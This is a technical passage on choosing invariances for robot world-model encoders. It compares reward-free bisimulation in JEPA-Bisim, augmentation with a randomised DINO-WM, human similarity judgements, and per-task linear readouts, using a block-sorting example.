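Suppose a robot arm has to push a block to a mark in one job and sort red blocks from grey ones in another. An encoder that ignores colour is more robust for the first job but useless for the second. If the training video is the same for both, no loss computed from the video alone can favour the right encoder for each job.

Bisimulation, the idea behind *JEPA-Bisim*, originally avoided this problem. It treated two states as equivalent only if they led to the same rewards as well as the same futures, and in the sorting job the reward depends on colour. *JEPA-Bisim* leaves out the reward so that one model can serve tasks not yet chosen, and it therefore treats red and grey blocks that move alike as the same state. Leaving out the reward also weakens the theory, because the bound on the difference in planning cost between two similar states then grows in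 proportion to the plan's length instead of levelling off.

A designer can instead list the harmless changes and train on examples of them, but the list has to cover the changes the model will meet. In the maze, the randomised DINO-WM lost nothing under mild background changes but fell from 82% to 64% under a strong gradient outside its training range. Human similarity judgements, which improved the robustness of vision models, can replace the list, but people have to provide them, and the judgements reflect what people notice rather than what a particular robot needs.

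The remaining option is to keep colour in the embedding and train a separate readout for each job, which can use colour or ignore it. If the encoder has recovered the factors up to a rotation, a linear readout can ignore colour, so one encoder can serve both jobs. To learn to ignore colour, the readout still needs training examples in which blocks of different colours have the same right answer. But it has far fewer weights to learn than the encoder, and the designer knows the job by the time they train it.
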